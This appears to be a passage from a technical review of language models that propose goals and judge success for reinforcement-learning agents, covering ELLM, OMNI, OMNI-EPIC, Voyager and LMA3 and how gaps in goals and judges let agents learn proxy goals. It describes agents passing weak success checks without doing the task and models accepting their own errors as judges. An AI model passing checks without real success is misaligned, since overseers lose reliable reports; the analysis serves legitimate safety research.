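ELLM gives no reward for achieving even a good suggested goal if the transition captioner cannot describe the result. In Crafter, this captioner describes one action at a time, using a verb and a noun. The state captioner lists the kinds of things in view, the kinds of items the agent carries and any needs such as hunger, but no numbers or positions. One of Du and colleagues' later test tasks was to plant two plants in a row. They pointed out that no ELLM agent could have learned this in pretraining, because the captions cannot describe a row. Another test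 task was to chop four trees one after another, which ELLM discourages by rewarding "chop tree" only once per episode.

Hafner saw agents trained on Crafter's own rewards build houses, tunnels and bridges, but Du and colleagues give "build a house" as an example of a suggestion that the game's physics does not allow. Crafter has no single action for building a house, so ELLM has no caption that could match the goal and treats a reasonable suggestion as impossible.

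For the robot with the cup and the tray, a captioner of this type might report that the cup is on the tray but not where the tray is. The language model's input would then not show that the tray is always at the left end of the counter. The model might still suggest moving the tray to the right by chance, but the robot could not earn a reward for doing so.

Hand-written captioners also need access to a simulator's internal state, which a real kitchen doesn't provide. Du and colleagues therefore trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Its sentences were more varied, so they lowered the threshold T to 0.5. The agent's performance dropped but stayed fairly good.

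On average, the trained captioner missed 11% of the goals that the agent achieved. It missed every case of "chop grass" because people had described the outcome, collecting a sapling, rather than the action. The captioner therefore created a new gap, since Codex had suggested this goal and the researchers had included it in the prompt. The lower threshold also produced many false rewards between goals that shared a word. For example, an agent that chopped a tree was likely to be rewarded for chopping grass as well. LMA3 avoids a fixed set of captions by having a language model describe what happened.

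### Missed goals and wrong goals

The simulated house gives a cleaner measure of both kinds of error, because the correct places for each object are known from a survey of where people would put it. The house comes from *Housekeep* (2022), a benchmark in which a robot has to tidy up without being told where things belong. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects in each, and asked a version of GPT-3 whether each object belonged in each possible place. The robot could then earn rewards for picking up an object from a place GPT-3 had rejected and for putting it in one GPT-3 had accepted.

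| Room | Correct placements the model accepted | Wrong placements the model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 87.6% |

The model was better at ruling out the kitchen sink as a place for a vase than at picking the right place. Some of its errors are debatable. For example, it put a vase on the living room table, which the answer key counts as wrong.

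A model that rejects most wrong placements can still accept many of them, because wrong placements far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a room has 6 correct placements and 60 wrong ones. If the model accepts 85% of the correct placements and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, the robot will get about 5 correct goals and 6 wrong ones.

The robot tidied up much more successfully in the first two rooms, where the model had accepted most of the correct placements. The model rejected incorrect placements most reliably in Room 3, but the robot still did much worse there than in the first two rooms. With only four rooms, this is weak evidence that missed goals hurt performance more than wrong ones here. The Crafter run with the two-example prompt is consistent with this, since the agent did about as well even though far more of the suggestions were bad.

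This makes sense given how each error affects training. If the agent can't achieve a wrong goal, it gets no reward and learns little from it. If it can, it wastes some time on the goal, but later training on the real task can correct the habit. A missed goal is never rewarded during pretraining, and if other skills build on it, the agent misses those as well.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for rewards from vision-language models. In its experiments, agents that received some rewards for instructions they had not carried out did worse than an agent with no instruction rewards. But the agent without instruction rewards still had a reward for novelty, whereas an ELLM agent has no other reward in pretraining when a goal is missing. A false reward also differs from a bad suggestion, because an agent rewarded for "mine stone" without mining any has learned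 the wrong meaning for the words and may carry that into later tasks, while an agent that follows the suggestion "mine grass" has at least done what the words say. For proxy goals, then, a false reward could be the more dangerous error, even if a missed goal loses the agent more achievements.

### Newer models and possible remedies

Du and colleagues listed four ways to deal with missing goals: add a reward for novelty, put the agent's past achievements or other feedback into the prompt, put knowledge about the game into the prompt, or fine-tune the model on data from the task. Later systems have tried versions of these with much stronger models.

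In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran ELLM in a faster version of Crafter, with DeepSeek-V3 proposing goals. Crafter scores are a geometric mean of the success rates on all 22 achievements, so rare achievements strongly affect the score. After 5 million steps, ELLM scored 28.4%, against 24.8% for an agent with no language model, but results varied enough between runs that the difference could be chance. Neither agent ever collected a diamond.

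Both agents got far enough to need a wood pickaxe. This is weak evidence about the proposer, because the agent without a language model also got that far by learning from the game's own reward. Qi and colleagues do not report which goals DeepSeek-V3 suggested. It would be surprising if a current model did not suggest a wood pickaxe in a game like Minecraft, but a direct test would have to repeat the original set-up, rewarding the agent only for achieving suggested goals, and count the suggestions again.

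Feedback from the agent seems to help. In *AdaRefiner* (2023), Zhang and Lu had a small language model summarise the scene and how closely the agent was following the suggestions, then had GPT-4 propose goals from the summary. The agent completed 21 of the 22 achievements within 5 million steps, all except the diamond. Without the small model, the score fell from 28.2% to 9.6%. Zhang and Lu judged 83.8% of the suggestions reasonable, 12.8% against common sense and 3.4% impossible. This looks better than Codex's 64.9%, but they used only three categories and acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. Their agent also learned from the game's own reward, which it receives for making a wood pickaxe whether or not GPT-4 suggests one.

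Written knowledge about the game also helps. Fan and colleagues had a language model read the Crafter paper and part of the game's code, then extract the subgoals, including the wood pickaxe, and their dependencies. A second model, Qwen3-8B, used this list to plan. After a million steps, the agent scored 17.6%, or 13.1% if the planner did not receive the extracted knowledge. A similar agent with no planner scored 14.9%, so the planner's suggestions had no measurable benefit without that knowledge.

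Of the four remedies, only adding a reward for novelty does not require the model or a person to think of the missing goal. *SENSEI* (2025) does something similar. A vision-language model compares images of the environment by how interesting they are, and the agent is rewarded for reaching interesting states and for branching out from them into states it can't yet predict. This method doesn't need goals in words, so it also avoids the limits of a captioner. But novelty is a weak guide to something as specific as a pickaxe. In the original Crafter experiments, agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than 3 achievements per episode.

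An agent that is given a list of goals also inherits the list's gaps. Fan and colleagues' planner could choose subgoals only from the extracted list, which closely followed the game's achievements. The accompanying notes on game objects left out arrows, paths and lava. Fan and colleagues considered this minor because it has little effect on subgoal planning. But a player who walks into lava dies, and no subgoal on the list would have the agent practise avoiding it.

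## What happens when a model picks the interesting tasks?

Codex could leave the wood pickaxe out of ELLM's goals because it generated them from scratch. The main version of OMNI instead starts from a complete list of tasks, which a language model sorts into interesting and boring ones. The agent then rarely practises the boring tasks.

Zhang and colleagues wanted this filter because they distrust formulas for novelty. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty can keep earning reward by producing endless trivial variations. They instead use a language model, which has absorbed a sense of what people find interesting from its training text. They expect Goodhart's law to apply to the language model too if someone trains a task generator to score well on its judgments, and they suggest correcting the model with new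 human feedback.

### Measuring learning progress

OMNI first works out which tasks the agent is getting better or worse at. At regular intervals, it tests the agent on every task on the list. Let s be the success rate on a task and s₀ the success rate of an agent that acts at random. OMNI calculates

s′ = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀),

which is zero for an agent that succeeds only by luck. It then keeps two moving averages, the second of which trails behind the first:

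p_recent ← 0.1 s′ + 0.9 p_recent

p_gradual ← 0.1 p_recent + 0.9 p_gradual

While the agent is improving, the recent average is above the gradual one, and when its success rate settles, the two meet. Learning progress is the gap between them after a rescaling:

LP = | f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual) |, with f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 5% to 10% counts about 28 times as much as a rise from 90% to 95%. Because OMNI takes the absolute value, a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. OMNI then standardizes the scores across tasks and converts each one into a sampling weight between 0 and 1.

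Selecting tasks by learning progress is a good way to avoid those that are far too hard, but like learnability, it looks like a poor way to find a proxy goal. A robot that always takes the cup to the left end of the counter keeps failing when the tray is elsewhere, so its learning progress on those tasks stays at zero.

### Sorting the list

Many tasks with high learning progress are near copies of one another, and this is where the language model comes in. OMNI sorts the tasks as follows:

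1. It takes the task with the highest success rate among those it has not yet sorted, and adds it to the interesting set.
2. It tells the language model that the agent can do everything in the interesting set, and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring.
3. It repeats both steps until it has sorted every task.

In Crafter, "collect wood" might be the first task to enter the interesting set. The model then labels "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, and "place table" might enter the set next. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of every task labeled boring by 0.001.

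The Crafter experiments used a simplified game without hunger or enemies. The task list contained 15 tasks the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks were all numerical repeats, such as "collect 7 coal" or "make 3 stone swords". The impossible ones were placeholders that always counted as failures, included to measure how much time each method would waste on them. GPT-3 did the labelling.

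The second test was BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "pick up a red key". Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five instructions in a row, which gives 1,364 kinds of task. They used GPT-4 to pick the interesting ones. In both games, a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians over ten runs.

| Tasks learned | Uniform sampling | Learning progress only | OMNI |
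|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, all tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Most of the gain over uniform sampling in Crafter came from learning progress, but the filter added a good deal. The filter also helped in a shorter test that left hunger and enemies in the game.

### Who decided what was boring?

Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with an "oracle", a set of labels they had written by hand. The two did about equally well. Only one of the comparisons between them, made at four points in training, showed a statistically significant difference.

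The near-tie is weaker evidence of human-like taste than it sounds, because it shows mainly that the models could apply a definition of "boring" that people had given them. The researchers chose the 15 interesting tasks, created the 90 boring ones and gave the oracle the same division. They also wrote three worked examples for GPT-3's prompt, each of which marks numerical variations of a mastered task as boring. In BabyAI, the oracle counted only single instructions as interesting, and the worked examples given to GPT-4 marked recombinations of mastered tasks as not interesting.

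In 30-million-step runs of the main Crafter test, a much cruder filter did as well as GPT-3. This filter was a program that grouped task descriptions with similar wording and treated the rest of each group as boring. It fell behind when the researchers added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The program can classify such a task as new because of its wording, even though an agent that can do both halves has little left to learn. GPT-3 handled these tasks better, and its agents learned 96 tasks, compared with 101 with the oracle and 67 with learning progress alone.

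GPT-3 made a mistake when the researchers added synonyms to the list, so that "gather wood" appeared alongside "collect wood" as a separate task with the same success condition. It labelled the synonyms boring. They would be boring to a person, but this agent received its instructions as a bare set of words and was not told that "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing. With GPT-3's labels, the agent learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 using the oracle. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent did not know any synonyms, GPT-3 changed its labels and the agent learned 393.

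So the model had judged the tasks by what they would teach a person. The correction was easy, but it required knowing what the agent lacked, which usually nobody knows when the goal is a proxy.

### Dull variations and proxy goals

The filter changes the goal set more than a word like "filter" suggests. Leave out the impossible tasks and suppose that the other 105 all show equal learning progress. Without the filter, the boring tasks would make up 90/105, or 86%, of the agent's practice. With it, they make up

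(90 × 0.001) / (15 + 90 × 0.001) ≈ 0.6%.

Any single boring task comes up about once in 15,000 attempts. Even a boring task with high learning progress gets at most 1/500 of the practice of an interesting task with average learning progress, because before the filter no task's weight can exceed 1, and a task with average learning progress has a weight of 0.5.

This is sensible for learning many skills quickly, but it could be exactly wrong for ruling out a proxy goal, because the situations that separate a goal from its proxy are often dull variations. Moving the coin in CoinRun, the cheese in a maze, or a tray from one end of a counter to the other doesn't create a new skill. Someone who already knows that the task is about the tray would see "put the cup on the tray at the right end" as the same task again. All the dull variations together get the remaining 0.6%, which is less than the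 share of distinguishing levels that any of the three mazes needed under random sampling.

The order in which OMNI sorts tasks could make this worse. Suppose the list contains both versions of the tray task, and the robot has learned to go to the left end of the counter. It succeeds almost every time when the tray is on the left and almost never when it is on the right. OMNI processes the left-hand version first because its success rate is high, and labels it interesting. The language model then labels the right-hand version boring, as a minor variation on a task the robot can already do. The procedure would therefore keep the version in which the proxy works and suppress the one that exposes it. This follows from how OMNI sorts tasks, but none of its experiments included such a pair.

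OMNI's agents also did better on the boring tasks, which is a fair reply to this worry. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the totals suggests that they learned about 68 of the 90 boring tasks in Crafter, compared with about 46 for agents trained with learning progress alone. OMNI's agents had hardly practised these tasks, so skills from the interesting ones evidently carried over.

But these variations are a weak test of whether the agent learned a proxy goal. An agent that ignores the number in "collect 7 wood" and keeps gathering wood would presumably succeed at every version of the task. The result shows that the filter did little harm to the agent's competence, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to do.

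A better defence is that OMNI filters only goals. Crafter generates a new landscape for every episode, and BabyAI places its objects at random, regardless of how the language model rates the task. If a kitchen simulator moved the tray at random in every episode, the robot would sometimes find it on the right, even if that situation was boring. The danger is greater when the filter also selects situations, or when nothing varies them.

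### When GPT-4 writes the tasks

Because any fixed list of tasks is finite, Zhang and colleagues also built a version of OMNI without one. It trained an agent in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR. GPT-4 received the tasks that the agent could do well and those it had tried and failed, then suggested three new ones meant to be both learnable and interesting. It described each new task and wrote code to check for success. For "pick up an apple, then put it down", the code checks for a state in which the agent is holding the apple, followed by one in which it is not. OMNI then chose among the growing collection of tasks by learning progress.

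The agent learned 13 tasks this way, with "learned" now meaning a success rate above 60%. It learned 2 when a program added random tasks instead and OMNI chose among them by learning progress. It learned none when it practised random tasks without that selection.

The comparison favours GPT-4 for two reasons that have little to do with how well it chooses tasks. The random tasks could require up to ten states in a row, so most of them were far too hard. More importantly, the researchers scored each agent only on tasks that its own method had sampled. They had little choice, since nobody can test an agent on infinitely many tasks, but these scores don't show which tasks a method leaves out. If GPT-4 never suggests washing a plate, for example, an agent trained on its tasks won't score lower for being unable to wash one.

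One proposer might suggest 14 ways of finding an object, while another suggests 60 tasks from all over the kitchen. An agent that learns 13 of the first set scores higher than one that learns 10 of the second, though the second agent may be much more useful in a kitchen. A fairer test would give both agents the same tasks, chosen by someone else.

Many proxies would have gone unnoticed in this kitchen. According to the prompt given to GPT-4, the objects had fixed positions, so "go to the coffee machine" and "go to that spot by the wall" called for the same movements every time. The researchers also simplified the controls. If the object named in the task was in view and the agent chose an action the task required on it, the simulator automatically applied the action to that object. An agent asked to pick up an apple beside a tomato did not have to choose between them.

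### Generating the world as well

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed kitchen with environments that language models write entirely as programs, including the objects, their movements, the reward and the test for success. In principle this is a much better tool against proxies, because the models can write any environment, including one in which the tray has moved.

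OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of every task it has tried, with the code for each. One round goes like this:

1. The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar tasks, five that an agent has learned and five that it has failed.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
3. The same model writes the environment in Python, with up to five attempts to fix code that does not run.
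4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if GPT-4o finds it uninteresting.
5. A simulated wheeled robot trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that a robot has already learned.
6. Code written for the task checks for success. If the robot has failed, the system can revise the task and let it try again.

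In one run with actual training, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected only one task. The archive of failed tasks seems to matter, because when the researchers hid it from the task generator in a trial run, the generator proposed similar tasks again and the robots learned only 7. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) found that a language-model agent that set its own goals also kept generating tasks it had generated before, and that it was sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

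To measure diversity, Faldor and colleagues converted each task's description and code into a vector, projected the vectors onto a plane, divided the plane into a grid and counted the occupied cells. In long runs that skipped training and assumed robots would learn every task, OMNI-EPIC occupied significantly more cells than versions without the archive or without any request for interesting tasks. In shorter runs with real training, the differences were not always significant.

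Skipping the training lets some doubtful tasks count towards diversity. The prompt described a robot that could push objects but not pick them up or carry them, and it excluded tasks that required either. Yet one showcased task has the robot clear a construction site by picking up 15 pieces of debris and putting them into bins. The task's code counts touching a piece of debris as picking it up.

The grid is also limited as a measure of coverage because its axes and boundaries come from the tasks that the three versions generated, which leaves out any kind of task that none of them produced. A system could therefore fill every cell and still miss a large share of the relevant tasks. Measuring coverage requires an independent list of relevant tasks, since cell counts only measure how widely the proposals spread.

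Faldor and colleagues' second measure counts the tasks that the system has created, robots have learned and a language model rates as interesting compared with earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC's count rose throughout the runs, but it was the same with and without the last condition because the model rated every learned task as interesting. That is unsurprising, since a similar model had already screened the tasks for interest.

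It is hard to say how OMNI-EPIC would treat the dull variations that reveal when an agent has learned a proxy for the task. Faldor and colleagues give "kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions" as an example of an environment that is learnable but not meaningful. Yet a robot that has only seen the goal in one position can learn to kick in that direction and ignore the goal.

In practice the system was less strict than this example implies. In one run, two tasks both had the robot push a two-metre cube into a target zone on a 50-metre-square platform, with the cube and zone placed at random each time. The clearest difference was that the robot also started from a random place in the second task, which is a dull but useful variation. In another task from the same run, the robot had to push a box against a wall and climb over, and the box always started three metres ahead of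 the robot, with the wall two metres behind the box. A world varies in the ways that matter only if the model happens to write it that way.

OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate robot policy for each task. Faldor and colleagues note that they offer no evidence of generalization across tasks, so their results can't show whether the variety of tasks would keep a single goal-conditioned policy from learning a proxy.

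*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, which shares two authors with OMNI-EPIC, comes closer to an independent test. It trains one policy on many generated versions of Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter, but spends 20% of the training on the original game and measures success there. Mean return was 17% higher than with the best earlier method, and the agent sometimes won late-game fights that the other methods never won. Unless completing a level's goal earned a large bonus, however, agents ignored the goal and collected the game's ordinary rewards, such as those for eating and gathering.

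### Choosing goals by predicted learning progress

OMNI has to test its agent repeatedly on every task, which becomes impractical for a list of many thousands. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to predict the agent's success on any goal from the goal's wording. It estimates learning progress by comparing the model's current prediction with an earlier version's. Because similar sentences have similar representations, practice on one goal also updates the estimates for related ones.

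MAGELLAN was tested in a text world with 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved raising a carnivore. To raise a carnivore, the agent first has to grow plants and use them to raise a herbivore. Among the methods without hand-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached a 90% success rate in every category. A method with such groups learned faster, partly because it could set aside the impossible goals all at once.

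This is encouraging for proxy goals, since the system found a rare kind of goal and practised it without judging whether it was interesting. But the researchers supplied all 25,000 goals, so the result applies only to choosing goals, not to proposing them. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* mentions *SIMA 2* (2025), a game-playing agent built on Google's Gemini, among the systems that do both by having a language model write new tasks that take into account the agent's competence or learning progress.

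Unlike OMNI, *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* has the model estimate, before training, how much each task, once learned, would help with the others. The system then favours tasks on which the agent is making progress and which should help with others.

One experiment suggests that boring tasks can be valuable. The target was to hold at least 64 pieces of wood, and the task list also included smaller amounts. When the system used the model's estimates to have the agent practise smaller amounts first, the agent reached the target in 17% of attempts on average. An agent that practised only the full task never reached it, and neither did one guided by learning progress alone. Under OMNI's labels, most of these smaller tasks would have counted as distractions. The estimates did not have to be very accurate, since randomly shuffling them among the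 tasks kept some of the benefit across the study's four targets.

When all 256 tasks counted equally, the model's estimates sped up early learning for an ordinary agent but made little difference by the end. For an agent that could use skills it had learned for other goals, the estimates raised average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

This system also draws 10% of its tasks uniformly from the list, regardless of the language model's judgments, which would help keep dull variations from being suppressed. If OMNI did the same with its 105 achievable Crafter tasks, the boring ones would together make up at least about 8.6% of practice. Including the 1,023 impossible tasks on the list would cut that guaranteed share to 0.8%, so the safeguard works best when the list contains few impossible tasks.

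The other feature handles tasks the agent always fails, for which learning progress can't guide practice. The language model names other tasks that would show the agent is ready for the one it is failing, and as the agent masters those, the system gives it more practice on the failing task. In the wood experiment, success at 32 pieces triggered practice at 64. By the same rule, a robot that reliably puts cups on a tray at the left end of the counter but fails at the right end should look ready for the right end and would get more practice there. That would be close to choosing situations by regret, but the benchmark could not test it because its tasks differ only in their goals.

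## What happens when one model both proposes goals and judges success?

OMNI used program code to decide whether the agent had completed a task. Voyager and LMA3 each use the same language model to propose goals and judge success. This lets an agent practise goals for which nobody has written a test of success, but a single gap in the model's understanding can affect both the goals and the rewards.

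### How Voyager works

Voyager plays Minecraft by writing programs. Each task goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the player's state, including its inventory, surroundings, health and hunger, along with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It then proposes the next task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, using up to five related programs from Voyager's library as a guide.
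3. Voyager runs the program and collects error messages and feedback from the game, for example that the player needs two more planks.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 compares the player's new state with the task and decides whether the program succeeded. If it didn't, GPT-4 suggests a correction and rewrites the program.
5. Voyager stores a successful program in its library as a skill. After four failed attempts, it adds the task to the failed list and asks for another.

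Voyager doesn't train any network weights, so goal misgeneralization applies to it only by analogy. GPT-4 doesn't change during the run, and only the library and the lists of tasks grow. The nearest equivalent would be a stored program that passes the check but doesn't match its description. A person could find that fault by reading the program, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

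In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents that Wang and colleagues adapted to the game, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made iron tools after 21 rounds on average, compared with 135 for the only other agent that made any, and it made diamond tools in one of three runs. The researchers then moved it to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass. It completed each task in all three attempts, after about 20 rounds.

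GPT-4's goal proposals and its success checks both mattered. Replacing the proposals with random picks from a list of 101 items cut the number of items Voyager found by 93%. Voyager had already obtained everything on that list, so this result shows the value of a sensible order but is little evidence of which goals GPT-4 leaves out. Removing the success check cut the number of items by 73%. Voyager then wrote four versions of every program and moved on without knowing whether any had worked.

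### Goals that the judge cannot check

Voyager's judge receives no images of the game, because the available version of GPT-4 accepted only text. The prompt for proposing tasks therefore rules out tasks that can't be verified from the player's status alone. It gives "Placing 4 torches" as an example and excludes all placing, building, planting and trading. Another rule excludes building or digging a shelter, even at night, and gives the reason that the player should keep exploring. The prompt suggests task formats for mining, crafting, smelting, killing, cooking and equipping.

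This gap is large, because *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) describes building as one of the two main things people do in Minecraft. The researchers wrote the gap into the prompt, so it didn't come from GPT-4's training. GPT-4 was also able to write the programs. Voyager built a house and a portal when people looked at the game and described what was wrong with a structure.

The original prompt discouraged construction because the judge could not see the game. Smyth and Suglia gave a newer model, GPT-4o, screenshots of the game and changed the prompt to encourage construction. Their version built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds. They changed the prompt and added the screenshots together, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two. In a separate test of 50 attempts at structures the researchers chose, the judge approved 20, of which 18 were real successes.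 Both mistaken approvals were among the four pyramids it approved.

The rule in the original prompt was reasonable, because a judge that can't observe a structure can't check whether it is there. But limiting goals to those the judge can verify can remove goals that expose proxies. Placing and building tasks, for example, expose a proxy based on location because they change where things are. Suppose the kitchen robot's judge receives only a list of what the robot is holding. It can check "pick up the cup" but not "move the tray to the right end of the counter", so a rule like Voyager's would exclude the goal that most directly exposes the tray proxy. Voyager's prompt also discourages repeating a task unless the player needs more resources, which leaves little reason to practise an old skill under new conditions.

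A judge can narrow the goal set even without such a rule. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognize spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider. If it rejects four attempts in a row for this reason, the task goes on a list labeled "Failed tasks that are too hard" in the prompt. GPT-4 can propose the task again later, but it is instructed to avoid tasks that are too hard, so a goal the agent has already achieved can become rare.

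ELLM's captioner imposed a similar limit, since the agent received no reward for results the captioner could not describe. For commercial games, the automatic tests in *SIMA 2* check on-screen text, pixel colours and the agent's own key presses and mouse movements, so they can detect only outcomes that leave such traces. For tasks that were hard to test this way, the researchers used five human ratings per video. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes programs that read the internal state of software applications, but only the parts they can reliably inspect. A goal set built around these programs would favour outcomes that the software records.

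Even the goals that survive may have weak tests. In the prompt for Voyager's judge, one worked example treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the player killed a zombie, and another treats a full hunger bar as proof that the player ate. The judge receives the player's state only after the program has run, so a player who already had rotten flesh, or was never hungry, could pass without doing anything. Voyager would then store a useless program as a skill. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. In a system that trained a network, such a weak test would be reward misspecification.

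### How LMA3 works

LMA3's judge reads a written record of the whole episode, so it can check goals that depend on the order of events, such as cooking an onion before cutting a pepper. The agent acts in a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients, and each episode lasts 25 actions. ChatGPT has three jobs, each with its own prompt:

1. As goal generator, it receives the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved. It proposes a larger goal made up of two to four of them.
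2. The agent carries out its stored actions for each part, then tries random actions, favouring ones it has rarely used.
3. As relabeler, ChatGPT lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved in the episode, intended or not, and the step at which it achieved each one.
4. As reward function, it decides whether the agent achieved the proposed goal, each of its parts and each goal on the relabeler's list.
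5. For each goal description that passes, the agent stores the actions that led to it. If it already has a sequence for that description, it keeps the shorter one.

For the first 4,000 episodes there is no goal generator, and the agent picks at random from the goals it has found so far.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions. Some were simple, such as slicing a yellow potato, while others combined several actions or used broader terms, such as "cook two red ingredients". Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 test goals, which they withheld from the agent. They searched its stored action sequences using correct tests for these goals and found that it had achieved 98% of the goals.

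The number of descriptions overstates the number of skills, because "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" count as two goals. As another measure of diversity, the researchers grouped goals by the stem of their first word and used a formula from ecology. If p_s is the share of goals that begin with the stem s, the diversity is

D^q = (Σ p_s^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

With q = 0, this counts the stems. As q approaches 1, it gives a number that falls when a few stems dominate. For example, if nine of ten stems each make up 1% of the goals, the first measure is 10 and the second is about 1.6. Together, the two measures give a rough idea of the goal set's spread and bias. Neither would show whether the agent had practised with the tray in more than one place, since all those goals could begin with "put".

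The researchers tested what each part of the system contributed:

- They replaced 11 simple example goals in the relabeler's prompt with 11 more elaborate ones. This greatly increased the diversity of the goals, and many more of them combined several actions. The use of broad categories such as "ingredient" rose only a little.
- Removing the goal generator, so that the agent kept picking old goals at random, reduced diversity only slightly.
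- Diversity fell sharply when ChatGPT no longer had to write out its reasoning before answering.

A few lines of human writing therefore shaped the goal set more than the goal generator did. The generator's goals were also narrow, since nearly all the complex ones were recipes of some kind. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen offering little else to do. That can't be the whole explanation, because other goals recorded in the same kitchen included wasting food and packing potatoes and apples into the dishwasher. An agent that acts partly at random does things the generator would be unlikely to suggest, and the relabeler can turn them into goals.

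Every episode starts in the same kitchen, so none of this can show whether a varied goal set prevents proxy goals, and the researchers state that they did not study generalization. LMA3 also trains no neural network. Its policy is a table that pairs each goal description with a fixed list of actions. The entry for "pick up the yellow potato" works because the potato is always in the same place. If someone moved it, the agent would repeat the same actions and fail, however many other goals were in the table.

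### ChatGPT's errors as judge

Colas and colleagues compared the reward function with human labels on 100 episodes. The function rejected 9% of the true successes and accepted 9% of the failures. The sample contained only 44 failures, so the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%.

LMA3 keeps the shortest accepted sequence for each goal, which could make false acceptances more harmful than this rate suggests. Suppose the agent has a correct ten-step way to slice and fry a potato, and the reward function mistakenly accepts a six-step attempt that leaves out the slicing. The shorter sequence replaces the correct one and stays unless the reward function accepts an even shorter one. Repeated attempts create more chances for this mistake. The researchers did not measure how many stored sequences were wrong.

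The relabeler made a different kind of error by leaving out goals that the agent had achieved. The agent's score on the 69 test goals rose when the researchers used correct tests to search the stored sequences, so the agent had achieved some of these goals without the relabeler listing them. The reward function could not correct these omissions because it evaluates only the goals it receives.

The prompts contain small mistakes too. In one worked example for the relabeler, the player cuts a potato at step 85, but the answer gives step 84. A recording that stopped at step 84 would end before the cut. The reward function's prompt gives the correct step for the same event. A second check may therefore help even when the same model does both jobs, provided that the second prompt doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

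### When the proposer and the judge miss the same thing

An unreliable judge weakens the penalty for pursuing a proxy goal. Take a task that the agent either completes or fails, and let α again be the share of distinguishing situations in training. In all other situations, the judge's mistakes affect the proxy and the intended goal equally. In distinguishing situations, let t be the probability that the judge accepts the intended behaviour and f the probability that it accepts the proxy behaviour. An agent that follows the proxy then loses an average reward of

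α(t − f).

With a perfect judge (t = 1 and f = 0) and training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, α has to exceed 1% to rule out the proxy, as before. With LMA3's measured error rates (t = 0.91 and f = 0.09), this threshold rises only to about 1.2%. But if the judge accepted 71% of the proxy's failures, α would have to exceed 5%. If the judge can't tell the two behaviours apart, t equals f, and the proxy goes unpenalised however many distinguishing situations there are. Choosing situations by regret would not help either, because the measured rewards would show no regret.

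A good average score can hide this problem. If 1% of episodes are distinguishing and the judge is wrong in every one, its overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point. A sample of 100 episodes, like the one used for LMA3, would contain about one such episode.

Training can lose fewer distinctions when the proposer and judge share gaps than when their gaps differ. A distinction counts against a proxy only if the proposer produces a situation where it matters and the judge notices it. Suppose each misses 10% of the relevant distinctions. Training loses about 19% of them if the gaps are unrelated, but only 10% if the gaps coincide. However, nothing corrects shared gaps. Someone might move the tray by accident, creating a situation that the proposer would never have suggested. A judge with different gaps would usually notice that the robot had put the cup in the wrong place. A judge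 with the same gaps would not, so the robot would get its full reward and the attempt would be recorded as a success.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Colas and colleagues tested for shared gaps. The closest measurement is in *Verification Mirage*, where Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then check answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also checked every other model's errors. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. A model that would accept half of another model's errors would accept between 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own.

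Asking the same model to answer again is a poor check on its first answer. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. After five rounds of self-correction using the judge's verdicts, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the judge's approval. Larger models may do better, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The study concerns wrong answers rather than missing goals, but it shows that an error can pass from one role to the other within a single model.

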